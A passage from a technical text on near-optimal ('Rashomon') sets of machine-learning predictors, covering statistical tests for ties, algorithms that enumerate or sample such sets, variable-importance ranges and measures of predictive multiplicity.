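The near-optimal set as defined earlier has an absolute tolerance, which adds ε to the lowest risk. A relative tolerance multiplies the lowest risk by 1 + ε. If the best error rate is 20%, an absolute tolerance of one percentage point and a relative tolerance of 5% both allow error rates up to 21%. If the best error rate is 1%, the absolute tolerance allows up to 2%, twice as many errors, while the relative tolerance allows only up to 1.05%. On 1,000 test cases, error rates of 1% and 1.05% correspond to 10 and 10.5 errors, a difference no test could detect.

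An absolute tolerance on squared error also depends on the units, so a builder who switches from metres to centimetres has to multiply ε by 10,000. A relative tolerance avoids this but fails when the lowest training loss is zero, as it often is for large neural networks, because only predictors with zero loss then count as tied. Some methods for measuring uncertainty set a threshold on relative likelihood instead.

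Both rules refer to the lowest risk in the model class, which builders rarely know. In practice, builders compare against the best predictor they have found, so *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) includes a reference model in its definition. If someone later finds a better predictor, some members of the old set may no longer qualify.

### Training, validation and population risk

Nguyen and colleagues define the set of tied predictors by loss on the data at hand, as does Parikh's *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026). A search algorithm can use training loss directly, but a flexible model class may contain many predictors that have only memorised the examples. Their high validation loss distinguishes them from predictors that generalise.

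Parikh cites a standard result that the gap between measured and population risk is at most on the order of √(d/n). Here n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples.

A builder can avoid missing any member of the population set by using a larger tolerance on the sample. Suppose every predictor's measured risk is within g of its true risk. A predictor in the population set then has a measured risk of at most R_min + ε + g. Since R_min is at most g above the lowest measured risk, the predictor's measured risk is within ε + 2g of the lowest. If ε is one percentage point and g is half a point, a measured tolerance of two points is enough. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves a result of this kind that holds with high probability. However, the wider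 set also includes some predictors whose true risk is too high.

### Comparing two predictors on the same cases

Suppose predictors A and B each answer 1,000 yes-or-no test cases:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 50 | 50 |

Predictor A is 90% accurate and predictor B is 91%. The simplest way to check whether they are tied is to compute a confidence interval for each accuracy and see whether the two overlap. The 95% intervals here are about 88.1% to 91.9% for A and 89.2% to 92.8% for B, so by this rule they tie.

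The rule is crude. Raschka (2018), in *Algorithm Comparison*, likens it to a test for the difference between two proportions, but that test rejects equality at a smaller gap. If both accuracies have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, whereas the test rejects equality at 2.77. Both methods also treat the accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. But A and B answered the same cases, and the 50 that both got wrong don't help show which is better.

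McNemar's test uses only the cases that exactly one predictor got right. If A and B were equally accurate, these cases should split about evenly between them. Writing a for the number that only A got right and b for the number that only B got right, the statistic is

(b − a)²/(a + b) = (50 − 40)²/90 = 1.11.

If the two predictors were equally accurate, McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 1.11 gives no good reason to call B better. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses a version that subtracts 1 from the difference in error counts before squaring, which lowers the result to 0.9.

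A and B therefore tie, but they give different answers on 90 of the 1,000 cases. McNemar's test measures only how unevenly those cases split between A and B. If only A had been right on 500 cases and only B on the other 500, the statistic would be zero even though they disagreed on every case.

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent, so ten scans of one patient should not count as ten cases. It also assumes that nobody used the same cases to choose A or B. Dietterich cautions that the test compares two trained classifiers and gives little evidence about the algorithms that produced them, unless those algorithms give similar results across training sets and seeds. For algorithms fast enough to run ten times, he recommends a test that splits the data in half five times, trains on each half and tests on the other.

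### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A non-significant result may only mean that the test set is too small to detect a difference. In the example, B's measured advantage is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 2.9 points. The data are compatible with A being slightly better or B being almost 3 points better.

The test supports a tie only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance ε. It does at ε = 3 points, but at ε = 1 point the test is inconclusive and the builder needs more data. The table below shows the effect more data would have if A and B continued to disagree on 9% of cases.

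| Test cases | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level | 95% interval for a measured gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | −0.9 to 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 0.8 to 1.2 |

With the same proportions, McNemar's statistic passes 3.84 at about 3,500 cases, and the test then separates A from B. With 10,000 cases the difference is clearly real, but A and B still tie at ε = 2 points because the whole interval lies below 2. A builder who relied on the significance test alone would discard A over a difference too small to matter under that tolerance.

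More test data reduces the number of apparent ties but may still leave more than one predictor, because predictors with exactly the same risk stay tied no matter how large the sample is.

### Choosing among many candidates

Pairwise tests are a poor way to define a set of tied predictors. If three classifiers score 90%, 91.5% and 93% on 1,000 cases, and each pair disagrees on 9% of them, the middle classifier ties with both of the others, but the best and worst do not tie with each other. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs, so even if all were equally accurate, about 61 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level.

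The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest candidate whose average error rate is within one standard error of the lowest, without pairwise tests. To compute the averages, the builder divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains each candidate ten times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the ten error rates on the held-out parts. If the lowest average is 8.0% and its ten error rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the standard error is 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points, and the rule selects the simplest candidate with an average of up to about 8.5%.

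The one-standard-error rule requires an agreed ordering of the candidates from simple to complex, and fifty copies of the same network have no such ordering. It also requires a reliable standard error, but the usual formula treats the ten error rates from ten-fold cross-validation as independent even though the training sets overlap heavily. The threshold of one standard error is a convention and does not correspond to a stated chance of excluding the best candidate.

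Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, offer a procedure that does control that chance. It starts with a fixed list of candidates and tests whether they all have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the candidate that looks worst and tests the rest again. It stops when a test does not reject equality, and the remaining candidates form the model confidence set.

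In one version, the score for each candidate i is

t_i = (average loss of i − average loss of all remaining candidates) / standard error of that difference.

The largest score is the test statistic, and the candidate with that score is removed if the test rejects. Hansen and colleagues resample the data many times to find how large the score could be by chance. If successive tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, the procedure at the 5% level removes four candidates and stops at the fifth test. With enough data, the final set contains all the best candidates with at least 95% probability. Repeated testing does not inflate the error rate, because testing ends as soon as one test fails to reject.

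The procedure assumes that the expected difference in loss between any two candidates stays constant over time and that observations become less dependent the further apart they are. The difference must also vary from case to case, which rules out two networks that compute the same function. The result applies only to the candidates on the list.

The final set tends to be smaller when the data are more informative. When Hansen and colleagues compared forecasts of US inflation, few forecasts survived in an earlier period of volatile inflation, while a later, calmer period gave much less information for separating them. A large set can therefore include several inferior candidates. With unlimited data, the procedure removes every candidate that is even slightly worse than the best, so its target is the near-optimal set at ε = 0. A builder willing to accept a small loss of accuracy may want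 to keep some of the candidates it removes.

### Fifty medical classifiers at a time

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) show in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* how much the choice of test matters. They trained four types of image network on five medical datasets, with 50 copies for each of the 20 combinations. Within each group of 50, the copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. When overlapping 95% confidence intervals counted as a tie, all but two of the 1,000 networks tied with the best in their group.

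Small test sets explain some of this. The best copy of ResNet-50 misclassified 15 of 156 breast ultrasound test images, and the intervals would have separated only if another copy had misclassified at least 34. On 8,825 test images from abdominal CT scans, the best copy of ConvNeXt had an error rate of 4.0%, and an error rate of 4.9% in another copy was enough to separate the intervals.

McNemar's test found fewer ties than the overlap rule. Lockfisch and colleagues used it to compare the best copy in each group with the other 49 on the test images. The number of copies that the test could not separate from the best ranged from 6, for ConvNeXt on abdominal CT, to 48, for one network on blood cells. In 11 of the 20 groups, it was fewer than half. The near-universal tie is therefore due in good part to the overlap rule, which Lockfisch and colleagues describe as conservative and not a formal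 test.

McNemar's test probably overstated the differences, because the best of 50 measured scores is usually partly luck and each of the 49 comparisons used the ordinary 5% threshold, with no correction for their number. On abdominal CT, 33 of the other 49 ConvNeXt copies tied with the copy for which the researchers had tuned the learning rate, but only 6 tied with the best copy. Still, every group contained at least a few copies that the test could not distinguish from the best.

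### Adding the variation between training runs

Researchers often compare two methods by training one network with each and concluding that the higher-scoring method is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, argue that this ignores how much the score would change with another random seed. They study medical imaging, including segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour. The usual measure for segmentation is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match.

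They start from an existing formula for the standard error of the difference between two methods and add the variance due to the seed:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here n is the number of test images, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores across images, and r is the correlation between the two networks' scores. The new terms δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of each method's overall score across seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first part of the formula but not the δ terms. With the values that Sanchez and colleagues use (s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01), the formula gives these minimum gaps for keeping the chance of a wrong ranking below 5%:

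| Test images | Minimum gap without seed variance | Minimum gap with seed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that researchers need a difference of more than about 3 percentage points to rank two classifiers confidently, and that a 1-point difference is unreliable however large the test set. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point difference leaves more than a 5% chance of a wrong ranking.

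The value of δ is the weak point because it comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, in which the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Sanchez and colleagues expect seeds to matter less on larger test sets, so the minimum gaps in the lower rows may be too high.

The seed terms belong in a comparison of methods, where another training run could reverse the ranking. A builder choosing between two finished networks should leave them out, because any difference in accuracy the seed caused is now a real difference between the two. Researchers comparing methods can reduce the seed terms by averaging over several runs. With ten runs of each method and a very large test set, the minimum gap in the formula falls from 0.023 to about 0.007.

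## Finding the members of the near-optimal set

Ordinary training returns one predictor, so a builder has to search for others before testing whether they tie. For some small model classes, a program can list every member of the near-optimal set. Nobody can do this for a neural network, and the methods that work on networks find only some members. The complete lists also help to judge methods that use less compute, because they show how much of the set those methods miss.

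### Listing every decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case and makes a prediction at the end of each path, at a point called a leaf. Let T(d, k) be the number of different trees with at most d questions on any path and k questions to choose from, ignoring the predictions at the leaves. A tree is either a single leaf or a first question with a smaller tree on each side, so

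T(d, k) = 1 + k · T(d − 1, k − 1)², with T(0, k) = 1.

With 20 questions and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees. A program that checked a billion trees a second would take more than 260 years to check them all.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) avoid checking most of them. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, they present TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole near-optimal set for trees of this kind. The user supplies a dataset with yes-or-no features, a relative tolerance and a penalty λ for each leaf. The program scores a tree by

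objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

and returns every tree whose objective is within the tolerance of the lowest. Because the objective uses training cases, some of the listed trees may do worse on new data.

The program builds trees step by step. At any stage, some leaves are final and others may still split. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, λ is 0.01, and the best tree has four leaves and 110 errors. Its objective is 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15, and a tolerance of 10% allows objectives up to 0.165. A partial tree with four leaves whose final leaves already make 130 errors has an objective of at least 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.17, even if its other leaves make none. The program can therefore discard it and every tree that extends it.

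Two refinements let the program discard more trees. The first counts unavoidable errors. When two cases have identical features but different labels, every tree gets at least one of them wrong. If the final leaves make only 120 errors, the lower bound is 0.16, but eight such unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves would raise it to 0.168, which is again too high. The second skips any split that would raise the bound too far. Without those eight errors, the tree might qualify as it stands, but any further split would add a leaf and raise the bound to 0.17.

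The resulting lists can be very long. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% gave about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS saves memory by grouping trees and branches that have the same objective. It can also sample trees uniformly at random when the whole set doesn't fit in memory.

A list of near-optimal trees made for one measure can also be used for others if the tolerance is wide enough. Balanced error is the average of the error rates in the two classes. If the larger class makes up a share q of the data, a tree's ordinary objective is at most 2q times its balanced objective. With 70% of cases in one class, a list of all trees with ordinary objectives up to 0.28 therefore includes every tree with a balanced objective up to 0.20. Xin and colleagues also prove that a wide enough list contains the best tree for the data left after removing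 a group of records. If the best objective is 0.15 and 1% of the records are removed, a tolerance of 13.4% is enough.

### Rule sets

*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) applies similar pruning to rule sets. A rule set predicts "yes" if at least one of its rules fits the case and "no" otherwise. Adding a rule cannot remove a false alarm, so the share of false alarms plus λ times the number of rules is a lower bound on the objective of every set built by adding more rules. Missed cases do not count towards the bound, because a later rule may catch them. The paper describes this search as harder than the one for trees, whose structure allows more pruning.

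A user who needs only the size of the near-optimal set can estimate it without listing every member. The program draws random parity conditions, such as "an odd number of rules 2, 5 and 9 must be present". Ten such conditions divide all possible rule sets into 1,024 cells. If one random cell contains 40 qualifying rule sets, the estimate is 40 × 1,024, or about 41,000. The program repeats this with new conditions and takes the median; for 95% confidence, its formula requires 101 repetitions. Drawing rule sets from random cells also gives a nearly uniform sample of the near-optimal set.

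### How many trees the usual methods find

A complete list of near-optimal trees lets researchers test the obvious alternative, running an ordinary tree-building method many times on random parts of the data. Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with three methods of this kind and with a Bayesian method that samples trees directly. On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, the Bayesian method found 488 distinct trees and the others found about 20,000. Even if all 20,000 had been near-optimal, they would have made up only 0.02% of the set. Across the experiments, most of the trees from these methods were not near-optimal.

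This comparison probably overstates how much behaviour the usual methods miss, because Xin and colleagues counted trees rather than distinct sets of predictions. Two trees that apply the same tests in a different order can give the same prediction for every case, much as neural networks with different weights can compute the same function.

### Faster lists that may be incomplete

TreeFARMS becomes slow or runs out of memory with deeper trees or more features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that also lists the complete set, but in order of the trees' objective, so a user who stops it early still has the best ones. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents RESPLIT, which is faster but doesn't guarantee the complete set. RESPLIT first chooses the upper parts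 of trees by checking how well a quick method could complete them, then runs TreeFARMS on each unfinished branch to find small subtrees that fit there.

PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, also relies on quick completions but uses them to prune the search:

1. For each possible first question, the program splits the data and quickly builds one good tree on each side.
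2. If the two trees together exceed the allowed objective, it drops the question.
3. Otherwise, it searches each side in the same way. The allowance for one side is the total allowance minus the objective of the tree already found on the other.
4. If it finds a better tree on one side, it raises the allowance for the other side and searches that side again.

TreeFARMS drops a branch of the search only if even an ideal completion would exceed the limit on the objective, so it never loses a member of the set. PRAXIS drops a branch if one quick completion exceeds the limit, so it can miss members. Suppose the limit is 100 errors, ignoring the leaf penalty, and the quick trees on the two sides of a split make 55 and 48. PRAXIS drops the split because the total is 103, even if the best possible trees would make 50 and 47, for a total of 97. Every tree it returns qualifies, because the program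 computes each tree's objective.

Heile and colleagues timed the four programs on trees of depth five, with a penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. A dash means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min | 11 min | 49 s | 0.8 s |
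| Adult | 48,842 | 209 | – | 16 h | 1.5 h | 4.5 min |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min |

Heile and colleagues measured how many trees PRAXIS misses on 22 datasets for which an exact program could supply the complete list. With a leaf penalty of 0.02, PRAXIS recovered essentially every tree on 20 of them and more than 99% on the other two. With a penalty of 0.005, its lowest average recovery was 98.4%. Heile and colleagues think the missing trees are unlikely to change later analyses. That is reasonable for averages over the set, but less certain for a maximum or minimum, which can depend on a single tree. The missing trees also tend to be those with branches that the quick method completes badly, so they are not a random sample.

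The PRAXIS paper reports that RESPLIT did much worse on four large datasets, returning either none or a small fraction of the estimated set. On Churn and Electricity, none of RESPLIT's trees qualified, and PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best. Babbar and colleagues had earlier described RESPLIT as a reliable approximation of the full set, and all four of them also worked on PRAXIS. Running PRAXIS's quick tree-builder on resampled data for as long as PRAXIS ran also recovered little or nothing.

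### Finding only the extremes

A builder often needs only one fact about the set, such as how little and how much a good predictor can depend on a patient's age. Finding these two limits is an optimisation problem, which can sometimes be solved without listing the set's members.

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define a predictor's reliance on a variable as the change in its loss when a random draw replaces the variable's true value. The change is either the ratio of the new loss to the old or the difference between them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend this from one predictor to the whole near-optimal set. Model class reliance is the range from MCR−, the lowest reliance of any member, to MCR+, the highest. If MCR+ is low, a builder can drop the variable with little increase in loss. If MCR− is high, every good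 predictor in the class depends on the variable. The range does not depend on which training algorithm the builder uses.

The earlier example with two identical inputs shows how wide the range can be. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is 2x₁ plus noise with variance 1. Every predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose weights add to 2 has an expected squared error of 1. Replacing x₁ with the value from another random case, x₁′, changes the prediction by w₁(x₁′ − x₁), which adds 2w₁² to the expected squared error. The predictors with weights (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) therefore have reliances on x₁ of 0, 2 and 8. If the model class excludes negative weights, model class reliance at ε = 0 runs from 0 to 8. A builder who trained once and obtained (1, 1) would see only a reliance of 2.

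To find MCR−, a program must minimise reliance over the predictors with R(f) ≤ R_min + ε. A standard technique moves this condition into the quantity to minimise:

reliance(f) + γ · (R(f) − R_min − ε), with γ ≥ 0.

For a member of the near-optimal set, the added term is zero or negative, so the lowest value over the whole model class is a lower bound on MCR−. The program tries several values of γ and keeps the highest bound. For linear predictors with squared error and γ of at least 1, each trial is a convex problem about as hard to solve as an ordinary regression. A similar calculation gives an upper bound on MCR+.

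The calculation is much harder for other model classes. For trees, Xin and colleagues computed reliance for every listed member and took the lowest (MCR−) and highest (MCR+) values. In a survey about bar coupons, the two features recording how often a person visited bars had by far the highest MCR− and MCR+, so every good tree depended heavily on them. For a neural network, the optimiser may stop at a local optimum, so the range it finds may be narrower than the true one.

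Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that the leading exact solvers for one broad class of optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) uses an optimisation program to check a decision based on a tree's predictions. The program searches for the lowest-loss tree under which the decision would miss its target. If that tree's loss is above the tolerance, the decision meets its target under every near-optimal tree, and the program can establish this without having to list those trees.

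The extreme values of a variable's importance reveal little about the rest of the set. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly et al., 2023) objects that model class reliance gives only the range of possible values and doesn't estimate the variable's importance. The range could be 0 to 8 whether nearly all members are close to 0 or spread evenly. The paper also found that existing importance measures computed over the near-optimal set were unstable.

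### Retraining with other seeds and settings

Retraining with new random seeds, as D'Amour et al. do, works for any model class. But each candidate requires a full training run, including those that turn out not to be near-optimal.

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) varies the hyperparameters and the model class instead. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. The search covers decision trees, gradient boosting (which combines many small trees), neural networks, support vector machines and penalised linear models. The tolerance is relative to the best predictor of any class, so a whole class can be excluded if none of its members falls within the tolerance.

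Evaluating every candidate model takes a lot of computation. Ewald and colleagues drew 8,000 settings for each of six learning algorithms and estimated the loss of each setting by cross-validation with 100 training runs, or 4.8 million runs for one dataset. They did this so that they could test TruVaRImp, a search that needs less computation, against complete results for the candidate list.

TruVaRImp trains a small initial sample of settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the loss of every untried setting, with a margin of error. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the lowest loss, which hasn't been found yet. If the lowest loss is between 0.100 and 0.104, a tolerance of 5% puts the threshold between 0.105 and about 0.109. A setting with a predicted loss of 0.101 to 0.104 is a member, and one with 0.112 to 0.118 is not. A setting with 0.103 to 0.110 is undecided.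 The program next trains the setting that would most reduce uncertainty about the undecided cases and the lowest loss. On average over nine datasets, TruVaRImp identified members more accurately than six other strategies, including random choice and ordinary hyperparameter tuning.

The results show that a search within one model class can miss many or all of the near-optimal models. On a version of COMPAS with yes-or-no features, the set included 178 gradient boosting models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees, along with members of every other class. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, none of the optimised sparse trees of the kind TreeFARMS lists came within the tolerance, so a complete list of near-optimal trees would have contained no model that was near-optimal across all the classes.

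Conclusions about variable importance also changed with the wider set. On COMPAS, a feature recording no prior offences had either almost no importance or almost the highest importance of any feature in most near-optimal trees from TreeFARMS. In most models in the wider set, it was between 25% and 60% as important as the model's most important feature.

Varying hyperparameters still reaches only part of the set. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a linear predictor that has two weights. On a plot of the two weights, the near-optimal predictors fill an ellipse. A penalised regression has two hyperparameters that pull the weights towards zero in different ways. Trying every setting of them on the same dataset produces only some of the predictors in the ellipse, although the others fit equally well.

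### Why a sample gives only a lower bound

Suppose members of the near-optimal set give one patient risks between 5% and 60%, and ten retrained copies give risks between 20% and 30%. The copies belong to the set, so their range can't be wider than the full range. Adding more copies either widens the observed range or leaves it unchanged. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, therefore judge a search method better if it finds more disagreement between predictions at the same loss.

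The claim that any estimate from a sample is too low holds only for measures based on extremes, such as the range of predicted risks or the share of cases on which any two members conflict. Estimates of averages can be too high or too low. For example, if 99 of 100 members agree about a case and one does not, only 2% of pairs disagree, but a sample of two that includes the exception would put the figure at 100%. Even for extremes, the estimate is a lower bound only if every sampled predictor is in the set, and a noisy estimate of loss can let in some that are not.

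Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If 1% of training runs produce a classifier that relies on surgical ink, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 runs will produce one. Even if none does, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 6%.

Repeated training may never find some members of the set. A training algorithm is biased toward certain solutions, and changing the seed usually leaves most of its biases in place. For example, an algorithm that always picks the most informative first question will never return a good decision tree that begins with a different one. For the same reason, the share of retrained copies that behave a certain way depends on the training procedure, so it doesn't measure the share of near-optimal predictors that behave that way.

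### Sampling near one trained network

It takes less computation to start from one trained network and change its weights slightly. Hsu and colleagues do this with dropout, which developers normally apply during training to reduce overfitting. One version sets random weights to zero, and another multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1 and variance α. The builder measures the loss of each altered network and keeps those within the tolerance. Testing each candidate takes only a pass through the data, but the builder must have access to the weights.

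For a linear predictor, it is easy to calculate how much noise the tolerance allows. Multiplying weight w_j by random noise changes the prediction by an amount with mean zero and variance α·w_j²·x_j². The expected squared error therefore rises by

α · Σ w_j² · (average of x_j²).

In the example with two identical inputs, starting from weights (1, 1) with α = 0.01 raises the expected error by 0.02. Hsu and colleagues derive related results for linear predictors and a bound for neural networks. This bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so for deep networks it is more useful to measure each altered network's loss.

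In the same example, this method misses much of the near-optimal set. With α = 0.01, w₁ usually stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and the reliance on x₁ between about 1.3 and 2.9, although the true range is 0 to 8. The weights (2, 0) are just as good, but each is ten standard deviations away. Raising α to 1 would let the method reach them, but only about 8% of the altered predictors would then have a loss within 0.02 of the best. In a large network, where many more weights have to stay in balance, the share would probably be far smaller.

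Adversarial weight perturbation is more targeted. For a chosen case, it adjusts the weights to push the prediction towards each possible class in turn while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. This searches directly for near-optimal models that disagree on the case, but it requires a separate optimisation for each case and class.

Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on six small financial and medical datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Adversarial perturbation found the most conflict, and dropout usually found more than retraining. On two of the datasets, two of the measures were close to zero under retraining, so a builder who only retrained would have seen almost no conflict on those measures. Per model, dropout was 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. On the four datasets with complete timings, dropout was about 1,100 to 5,300 times as fast as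 adversarial perturbation, which therefore took about 20 to 40 times as long as retraining.

Dropout's advantage over retraining may not carry over to large networks. Hsu and colleagues note that dropout may explore only predictors close to the starting network there, and find less conflict than retraining does. They suggest training a few networks from different seeds and applying dropout to each, which takes little more computation than the training alone.

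In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng aim for a small sample of models whose predictions have different explanations. Their sampler uses ε-subgradients. A vector g is an ε-subgradient of the loss L at weights w if L(v) ≥ L(w) + g·(v − w) − ε for all weights v, so g acts as a slope of the loss, with an allowance of ε. The sampler works with any starting model and loss function. Li and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded the range of explanations from exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS with up to about 100 times fewer models. A sample can't have a wider range than the full set it comes from, so any wider range must come from a difference in the model class, the tolerance or the way of measuring explanations.

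### Training predictors to differ

The methods so far either wait for differences to appear or search for them near an existing network. Another approach trains several predictors f₁, …, f_K to fit the same data and penalises them for being alike:

total loss = Σ (training loss of f_k) + λ · Σ (similarity of f_j and f_k),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. A higher λ puts more weight on difference and less on accuracy. The main choice is how to measure similarity.

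Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the predictors one after another and use unlabelled examples, ideally from conditions unlike the training data. For a yes-or-no question, let p₁ be the first predictor's probability of "yes" and p₂ the second's. With the first predictor fixed, the second minimises

training loss of f₂ + λ · average of −log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ],

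where the average runs over the unlabelled examples. The expression in square brackets is the probability that two answers drawn independently from the predictors would differ. If p₁ is 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7 when p₂ is also 0.9 and 0.2 when p₂ is 0.1.

In the skin-lesion example, suppose every malignant lesion in the training photographs has an ink mark and no benign one does. A first classifier might learn to detect ink. A second is trained to fit the same labels but disagree with the first on unlabelled photographs. If those photographs show unmarked malignant lesions and marked benign ones, training would push the second classifier to use the lesion itself, because that fits the labels and gives the opposite answers to the ink detector on the new photographs. If ink and cancer were linked in the unlabelled photographs too, the second classifier could not disagree with the first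 on them without contradicting what it had learned from the labelled ones.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train all the predictors together as separate output layers, or heads, on one shared network. This costs little more than a single training run. They measure similarity by mutual information:

I(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the fraction of unlabelled examples on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. Mutual information is zero when one head's answers carry no information about the other's. Two heads that always give opposite answers have high mutual information, so the penalty rewards independence rather than disagreement. A head that always answered "yes" would also have zero mutual information with every other head. To prevent such constant answers, a further term keeps each head's share of "yes" answers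 close to a chosen value, such as the share in the training data.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) instead compares the predictors' input gradients, which show how each output would change with small changes to the input. It penalizes similar gradients during training so that the predictors respond to different features. One of its tests uses collages of several small pictures, any one of which is enough to determine the label. Ordinary training tends to produce a predictor that relies on the simplest picture and ignores the others.

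Forced diversity can find members that retraining would almost never produce, which raises the lower bound on the spread. But the penalty favours any disagreement, whether or not it is reasonable. If a first classifier is right on 95% of the unlabelled examples and a second disagrees with it on 30%, the second can be right on at most 75%. Even if it corrects all of the first one's mistakes, those are only 5% of the examples, and it must be wrong on the other 25% where they disagree. If the two disagree on every example, the second is right on at most 5%. Both can still have the same validation loss, because they disagree only on examples unlike the validation data.

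A flexible enough network can fit the training data while giving almost any chosen labels to the unlabelled examples, provided it can tell the two kinds of data apart. The near-optimal set then contains a member for nearly every possible labelling of those examples. Some members might rely on a particular camera's sensor noise or on a medically irrelevant patch of background, and nobody would deploy them. Teney and colleagues try to exclude such predictors by restricting their models to the directions in which real inputs vary. This removes sensitivity to meaningless changes in individual pixels, but the models can still rely on surgical ink because it varies in real photographs.

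## Using the near-optimal set to measure uncertainty

A builder who has several members of the near-optimal set can easily compare their predictions for a new case. The first of three proposals by D'Amour and his colleagues was to use the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty.

The spread of predictions across the tied predictors measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which predictor is right, rather than randomness in the outcome. If every predictor gives a patient a 50% risk, there is no spread, and the outcome is like a coin toss. If half give 5% and the other half 95%, the average is also 50%, but evidence about which half is right would greatly change the forecast.

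### Partial identification

The proposal has a precedent in causal inference, the study of what would happen if somebody intervened. Data often can't determine the size of an effect but can rule out some values. Partial identification means reporting all the values that remain, instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) derived ranges of this kind.

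Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug, and 70% of those who took it recovered, compared with 50% of the others. Doctors chose who got the drug, so the two halves may have differed from the start. If everyone had taken it, the overall recovery rate could have been anywhere from 35%, if none of the other patients had recovered on it, to 85%, if all of them had. By the same reasoning, the rate could have been anywhere from 25% to 75% if nobody had taken it. The drug's effect on the overall recovery rate is therefore between 35 − 75 = −40 and 85 − 25 = +60 percentage points.

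More patients of the same kind would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe how an untreated patient would have done on the drug. Assuming that the drug never prevents a recovery narrows the range to between 0 and 60 points, and a reader who doubts that assumption can use the wider range.

A range over the near-optimal set works similarly, with tied predictors in place of unobserved outcomes. But it is less reliable than the range for the drug because it also depends on the model class, the tolerance ε and how thorough the search was.

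### Four measures of disagreement

The simplest measure for a single case x is the range of predicted probabilities across the near-optimal set S:

range(x) = max f(x) − min f(x), over all f in S.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, instead count changed decisions. They compare the members of S with a baseline predictor f₀, usually the one the builder intends to deploy, on n cases. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member conflicts with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single member conflicts with it:

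ambiguity = (1/n) · Σ max over f in S of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

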